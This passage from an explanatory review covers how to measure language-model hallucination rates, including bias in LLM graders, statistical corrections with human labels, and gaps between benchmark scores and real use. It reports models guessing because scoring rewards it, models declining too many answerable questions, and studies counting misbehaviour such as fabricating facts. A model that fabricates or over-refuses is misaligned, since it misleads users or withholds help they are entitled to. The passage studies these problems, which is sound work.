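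High agreement between a grader and people does not rule out these problems. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example with 860 student essays on four topics. The average score from six language models agreed fairly well with human scores (weighted kappa = 0.66). A standard test on the models' scores found a highly significant difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had overrated the essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. In simulations with yes-or-no labels, biased graders with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time, compared with the usual standard of 5%.

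### Checking a sample by hand

Giving the grader the dataset's label is an easy improvement, and would probably have prevented the mistake about the Warriors. AuthorityBench (Khurana et al.) did this with Qwen3-8B as the grader. The grader then relies less on its memory, but it will also repeat any errors in the labels. It still can't check whether a source exists or supports the claim.

Khurana and colleagues also had two researchers label each of 1,500 responses. They report 90.7% agreement between the researchers and a kappa of 0.83, but they don't make clear whether the kappa compares the researchers with each other or with the grader. They don't report the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each combination of claim and citation. Those figures would show whether the surprisingly high hallucination rates on true claims with made-up citations came from the models or the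 grader.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026), which tests whether models invent things when writing computer code, checked its grader against human labels. The researchers labelled 138 responses, sampled across models and types of task, without seeing the grader's marks, then re-examined every disagreement. The grader matched the final labels on 94% of the responses and caught 93% of the hallucinations, and 89% of the responses it marked as hallucinated were hallucinations. The agreement may be slightly too high, since re-examining only the disagreements can raise it but not lower it.

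The human labels have to come from the responses under study, because a sample from HaluEval can't show how GPT-4.1 handles an invented attribution to the World Health Organization. For FalseCite, the sample should cover all nine combinations of model and citation type, with the same claims in all three citation conditions. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, or at least 270 across the nine combinations. He also warns against using these responses to improve the grader's prompt, because the grader would then look more accurate on them than on the rest.

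Human labels contain errors too. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reports that on two sets of summaries, two language models agreed with each other but contradicted the human label in about 9% of cases. When people reviewed a selection of these cases, they changed enough labels to raise both models' measured accuracy. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 82.4% of claims and with another on 94.1%. The annotators labelled different claims, but some of the gap seems to exist because the first annotator was more tolerant of overstatement.

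Bao and colleagues had at least two people label each summary and then discuss their disagreements. Agreement in the first round was sometimes no better than chance, but discussion raised it considerably. For FalseCite, annotators would first need a rule for responses that correct the claim but invent a source. Without that rule, their labels would be an inconsistent standard for correcting the grader's marks.

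### Margins of error that include the grader

A small human sample gives only rough estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and this uncertainty carries over to the corrected rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an approximate standard error, which in terms of hallucinations is:

SE = √[ r(1 − r)/n + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here r is the observed rate among n responses, t is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity. The human sample contains m₁ hallucinated responses and m₀ others. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the standard error, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues add small adjustments to make the margin more reliable with small samples.

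Suppose a researcher uses a grader on 10,000 responses and gets 63.62%, GPT-4o-mini's rate. Ignoring grading errors, the margin of error is about 0.9 points. If the researcher then checks the grader against human labels for 100 hallucinated and 100 other responses, and it gets 90% of each group right, the corrected rate is 67% with a margin of 5.6 points. Grading more responses would barely reduce this margin, because nearly all of it comes from having only 200 human labels.

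Confidence intervals that ignore the grader's errors are badly misleading. Lee, Zeng and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 graded responses, 200 human labels and a grader that was right on 90% of correct responses and 70% of incorrect ones. The usual 95% interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. Their corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

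### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, does not estimate sensitivity and specificity separately. It starts with the rate from a random sample of human labels and uses the grader to make that rate more precise:

estimate = h + λ(r − s)

Here h is the hallucination rate according to people in the sample, s is the grader's rate in the same sample, and r is the grader's rate over all responses. For example, if people find hallucinations in 48% of 200 sampled responses, and the grader marks 62% of the same 200 and 63.6% of the full set, the estimate with λ = 1 is 49.6%. The grader's tendency to mark too many responses cancels out because it raises both r and s.

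In a refined version called PPI++, software chooses λ to minimise the margin of error. If the grader's marks are only weakly related to the human labels, λ falls towards 0 and the estimate approaches the human rate. This makes PPI++ safer than the older correction, which divides by J and so becomes unstable as J approaches 0. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead. But it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

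The responses that people label have to be chosen at random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of the method to AI evaluation assume that the choice of items doesn't depend on earlier results. Labeling the most surprising responses first would break this assumption. The older correction is more flexible in that it lets a researcher deliberately label extra hallucinated responses, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

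How much the grader adds depends on how closely its marks follow the human ones. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally informative without a grader:

N_eff = N_lab / [1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N)]

N_lab is the number of human labels, N is the total number of responses, and ρ is the correlation between the grader's marks and the human labels. If half the responses were hallucinated and the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 75.2%, ρ² would be about 0.25. With 10,000 responses, 200 human labels would then be worth about 266. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4. At 0.4, the same 200 labels would be worth about 329.

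Even with these gains, a modest sample could not detect FalseCite's smallest differences. With human labels alone, 30 responses per condition would give a margin of about 23 points on the difference between no citation and random citations for GPT-4o-mini, which is small enough to confirm an increase of 40 points. Reducing the margin to 2.6 points, the gap between random and matched citations, would take about 2,600 labels in each condition if the two samples were independent. Labelling responses to the same claims in both conditions could reduce that number.

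## Can the score say how often a model hallucinates in use?

A score on a false-claim test is a conditional rate. It estimates how often a model goes wrong when someone has just given it a false claim of the kind in the test. People also ask models for recipes, emails, summaries and help with code, and a false-claim test contains none of these requests. The rate in use, which is the share of a model's answers to real users that contain a hallucination, depends on all of them:

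rate in use = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Each w is the share of messages that make one kind of request, and each e is the model's error rate on that kind of request. FalseCite provides evidence about one of the error rates but none of the shares.

Some invented numbers show how little one term can matter. Suppose 2% of messages contain a false claim and the model accepts 24% of them, which is close to GPT-4o-mini's rate on FalseCite without citations. Suppose also that the model makes an error in 5% of its answers to all other messages:

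0.02 × 0.24 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.0538

The rate in use is about 5.4%. Halving the acceptance rate to 12% would lower it only to about 5.1%, while halving the 5% would lower it to 2.9%. Someone who knew the 2% and the 24% but not the 5% could conclude only that the rate in use lies between 0.5% and 98.5%.

With the same two error rates, false claims would cause half of all hallucinations in a product where about 17% of messages contained one. That share is conceivable for a fact-checking service, but Mao and colleagues do not estimate it for any product.

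The 24% is also a doubtful estimate of how often the model accepts users' false claims. Users rarely type only a false sentence. They may ask whether a claim is true, or ask for an article that assumes it, and the type of request made a large difference in Sathyanathan and colleagues' tests. To estimate acceptance in use, a researcher would need false claims from real messages, in their original wording.

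### What real requests add

Models tend to know FEVER's famous subjects and SciQ's textbook science well, so they may do worse on a user's question about a local planning rule or a minor medieval bishop. Some other differences between the test and ordinary use lower the error rate in use, and others could raise or lower it.

Models usually hallucinate less often when they can search the web. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report published with the model, describes a test in which models wrote biographies of notable people and another model checked each factual claim online. The report's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows that without search, 3.7% of claims by gpt-5-thinking were wrong, compared with 24.2% for the older model o3. With search, the rates were 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking and below 6% for o3, according to the chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing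 Enabled)*. ChatGPT has search on by default, but many programs that call the same models do not use it, so one model can hallucinate at different rates in different products. Mao and colleagues mention no search tool for the models they tested.

Longer answers give a model more chances to make an error. If each claim in an answer has a probability q of being wrong and the errors are independent, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 5%, this probability is 5% for an answer with one claim and about 40% for an answer with ten. A false-claim test usually checks one fact at a time, so its score is a poor guide to how errors accumulate over a page of text.

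Unlike FEVER's claims, real questions can be unclear. A user may ask when "the treaty" was signed without saying which one. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that when models answered such underspecified questions, 52.0% of the answers were wrong. The models first stated what they assumed the user meant, or noted that something was missing, in only 27 of 471 answers. Across the whole study, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often, at 64.0%, but 40.2% of unhedged answers were also wrong.

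### Several rates for one model

The three tasks in HalluLens cover more of the problem than a list of false claims does. Each uses newly generated prompts, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training. In one task, PreciseWikiQA, models answer 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia. In another, LongWiki, they write at least a paragraph on each of 250 topics, and a grader splits the text into claims and looks for support for them in Wikipedia.

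The remaining task, NonExistentRefusal, tests how models answer questions about things that do not exist. Bang and colleagues made some of the names by mixing words from the names of real species or medicines, and had language models invent others, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. A model fails if it answers as though the thing were real. FalseCite rarely tests for this failure.

These are the error rates of five of the 13 models, all from 2024:

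| Model | Short questions: wrong when it answered | Long answers: claims without support | Invented things treated as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.2% | 29.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.8% | 43.1% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 54.6% | 13.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51.3% | 34.8% | 39.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2% | 60.6% | 86.4% |

GPT-4o was the best of the 13 models on long answers and tenth on questions about invented things. Llama 3.1 8B was tenth on long answers and second on invented things, partly because it readily refuses to answer. Bang and colleagues also include a leaderboard for news summaries, to cover hallucinations that contradict the input. GPT-4o's rate there was 1.5%. Any of these figures could be reported as GPT-4o's hallucination rate, but the 45.2% would be of little use to someone who only wanted summaries.

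The FalseCite figure for Mistral-7B without citations, 34.56%, is far below all three of the model's rates in the table. The versions of the model may differ, but the gap is unsurprising because contradicting a false sentence about Led Zeppelin takes less knowledge than answering a detailed question about a page chosen from across Wikipedia.

### Credit for "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary scoring encourages hallucination. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, as in an exam without negative marking. Developers want high scores, so they produce models that guess. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, propose changing how the most influential tests are scored. They think adding more hallucination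 tests would not help while the most influential tests still reward guessing.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and "I don't know" earns 0, a model that is right with probability p gains on average:

p − k(1 − p)

Guessing raises the expected score only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, any guess is worthwhile. With k = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with k = 3, more than 75%.

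A FEVER test with only two labels also rewards guessing. In FalseCite, by contrast, a model that replies "I don't know" to a false claim has not hallucinated, so it can get the same mark as a model that supplies the right date. The hallucination rate does not show which model would be more useful.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, score models with k = 1. Their test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The questions are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers, and the instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. The main score is:

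index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Here c, p and i are the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, and a is the number of questions the model declined. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. GPT-5 had more correct answers (39% against 36%) but a lower index because it seldom declined questions it could not answer correctly.

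Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", which is the share of incorrect answers among all the questions that the model did not get fully right, including those it declined. GPT-5's rate was 81%, but its incorrect answers made up about 49% of all questions. The rate measures how often GPT-5 gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, so it would stay the same if GPT-5 learned thousands of new facts but guessed as often about the rest.

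OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much the denominator matters. The *GPT-5 System Card* gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly and the share that it answered wrongly, without web access. The other two columns follow from those figures:

| Model | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions answered | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
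|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 76% | 99% |

The mini version of GPT-5 does better than the full version in the first and last columns and worse in the middle one. It declined to answer about half the questions, so it gave fewer wrong answers overall, but the answers it did give were less likely to be correct.

Models can decline too many questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test that asks models to describe people, places and other entities, reports that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave descriptions that matched the entity in 38.80% of cases. Llama's hallucination rate was 30.00% and Gemma's was 58.67%, because Llama declined far more of the questions. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined nearly half. A model that declined this often in daily use would produce few hallucinations, but it would annoy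 many users.

Short-answer tests don't measure the rate in use any better, because their makers choose hard questions. Jackson and colleagues tried each question on models from several companies to make sure it was hard enough. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) started with questions that reflect the interests of many users, but kept only those that were challenging for models. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned set of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, which OpenAI designed to be harder than earlier tests. Choosing hard questions makes it easier to tell strong models apart, but it also pushes the error rate well above what users would see.

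### Measurements on real requests

A more direct method is to sample real requests and check the answers. For the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, let the models search, and had a grader with web access look for errors. The first two columns of figures come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, and the last from SimpleQA:

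| Model | Wrong claims, ChatGPT-style prompts | Responses with a major error, ChatGPT-style prompts | Wrong answers, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 40% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 47% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 52% |

gpt-5-thinking answered 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong, but fewer than 5% of its responses to ChatGPT-style prompts had a major error. Easier questions and web search both contribute to the gap, but the table doesn't show how much each contributes. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by about an eighth, while the share of responses with a major error fell by 78%, so SimpleQA would have understated the improvement on ChatGPT-style prompts.

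These are probably the closest published figures to a major chatbot's hallucination rate in use, but they depend heavily on the grader. People agreed with its verdicts on 75% of the claims they checked. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader usually caught more errors than the people did. Outsiders can't verify this because the conversations are private.

The level can also shift when a company measures again. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI reported in a later system card that GPT-5 Thinking made errors in 1.1% of claims and major errors in 7.3% of responses. If that report is accurate, the rate for claims fell by three quarters while the rate for responses rose by half, for what appears to be the same model. Different prompts or a different grader could explain these changes, so the two sets of figures are not reliable evidence of a trend.

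OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations in which earlier models had gone wrong.

Researchers outside the companies have had to use smaller samples. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports hallucinations in 163 of 400 real dialogues, or 40.8%. The rate reached 60% for mathematics and for questions about dates and calendars, which often require calculation as well as recall. Neither FEVER nor SciQ tests much calculation. The 40.8% is not comparable with OpenAI's 4.8% because it counts whole dialogues and is not limited to major errors.

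A financial company's chatbot provides an estimate for a single product. The chatbot looks up documents before it answers. As *K-FinHallu* (2026) describes, assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 responses for errors of any kind. Experts then examined 434 of the flagged responses and found hallucinations in 224:

(960 / 2,265) × (224 / 434) = 0.219

The 21.9% estimate assumes that the 434 were typical of the flagged responses and that the unflagged ones contained no hallucinations. *K-FinHallu* also presents a test with a balanced mix of deliberately inserted errors. Because this mix differs from the live service's, the paper calls the test a controlled stress test and does not claim that it reproduces real use. FalseCite would also fit the description of a controlled stress test.

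Replacing real users with simulated ones can change the result too. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reports significantly more hallucinations in conversations with people than with simulated users. People asked for specific things, such as a weather forecast or a web address, that the assistant often could not supply. However, the people marked the errors in their own conversations, while outside annotators marked the simulated ones, so some of the difference may come from who did the marking.

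### Do different tests rank models alike?

A test that gets the hallucination rate wrong could still be useful if it ranked models correctly. The evidence that tests can do this is moderate. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. *HalluLens* tests 13 models on short questions, long answers and invented things. Its published tables give a rank correlation of about 0.6 between short questions and each of the other two tasks, and about 0.5 between those two. Models that do well on one task tend to do well on another, with large exceptions such as GPT-4o.

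Model rankings agree more closely when the tests are similar. Bang and colleagues found that models ranked much the same on their short questions as on SimpleQA, which makes sense because about 80% of SimpleQA's questions also draw on Wikipedia. Agreement between two sets of short Wikipedia questions is weak evidence that either one predicts how models rank on other tasks.

Scoring rules can also change how models rank. *SimpleQA Verified* ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro above GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. On *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the most correct answers, but Claude 4.1 Opus led the index, which penalizes wrong answers. In OpenAI's figures, o3 ranks second of four models on SimpleQA but last when they are ranked by how often their responses contain a major error.

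The best evidence on predicting real use comes from *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), published on OpenAI's research blog. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, and had five newer OpenAI models each write a new final reply. A grader then counted 19 kinds of bad behaviour, and they compared the rates with estimates from at least 200,000 private ChatGPT conversations per model.

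The rates predicted from public conversations were off from the private rates by a factor of about 3.6 on average. That is useful when rates range from about one in 100,000 to far higher, but too rough to distinguish a hallucination rate of 3% from one of 6%. When the models were ranked separately for each kind of behaviour, the rank correlation between public and private data averaged 0.57.

Sheahan and Carroll associate six of the behaviours, including fabricating facts, with agents, meaning models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. The prediction errors for these six as a group were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. They attribute this to WildChat's short conversations, which seldom involve tools. If real conversations that are two or three years old predict fabrication this badly, a list of sentences from 2017 is unlikely to do better.

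Tests can also agree for reasons that have little to do with what they are meant to measure. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from several companies on WildChat and compared the ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for more serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios. For the 11 models with both results, the rank correlation was 0.973. They suggest that both methods may largely reflect general quality, since newer models tend to be better at most things. FalseCite might likewise correctly rank a 2023 model below a 2026 one but not help in choosing between two current models.

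### What a fixed set of claims can compare

A fixed set of claims is better suited to measuring the effect of a change to a model or its prompt. A developer can test whether a new version accepts fewer false claims, or whether an added instruction to check the user's facts has any effect, without knowing how often the model hallucinates in use. The claims are the same each time, so differences in subject matter cannot explain the result. FalseCite's main finding, that citations raised the hallucination rate, comes from this kind of comparison.

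FEVER and SciQ have an advantage over newer tests here because their writers did not choose items based on what any current model gets wrong. OpenAI's user-reported errors come from conversations with earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. A new model that made just as many errors overall would make some of them on other prompts, and so would look better on that set. Tests that keep only the questions some models failed have the same weakness when those models are among the ones compared.

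A comparison is fair only if everything except the thing under study stays the same, including the prompt, how the software picks words, the grader and the denominator. The grader's error rates must also be similar in both conditions. The comparison is invalid if the new version trained on the test items and the old one did not.

The set also needs true claims, like those Khurana and colleagues used, or a model that has started rejecting more claims of every kind will appear to have improved. The researcher should also report how often the model declined to judge, since a version that answers "I don't know" more often can accept fewer false claims without getting better at identifying them.

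Using the same claims twice also makes the comparison more precise. Let b be the number of false claims that only the old version accepts, c the number that only the new version accepts, and n the total. The acceptance rate falls by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of:

SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

Suppose both versions are tested on the same 2,000 unrelated false claims. The old version accepts 480 and the new one 420, with 120 accepted only by the old version (b) and 60 only by the new one (c). The rate falls from 24% to 21%, and the 95% margin of error on the difference is 1.3 points. If each version were tested on a different set of 2,000 claims, the margin would be 2.6 points, and the 3-point fall would be barely distinguishable from chance.

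That result would hold for claims like those in the test, with the same wording. If the new version improved equally on real false claims, the rate in use would fall by the difference on the test multiplied by the share of messages that contain such a claim. If that share were 2%, a fall of 3 points on the test would lower the rate in use by 0.06 points.
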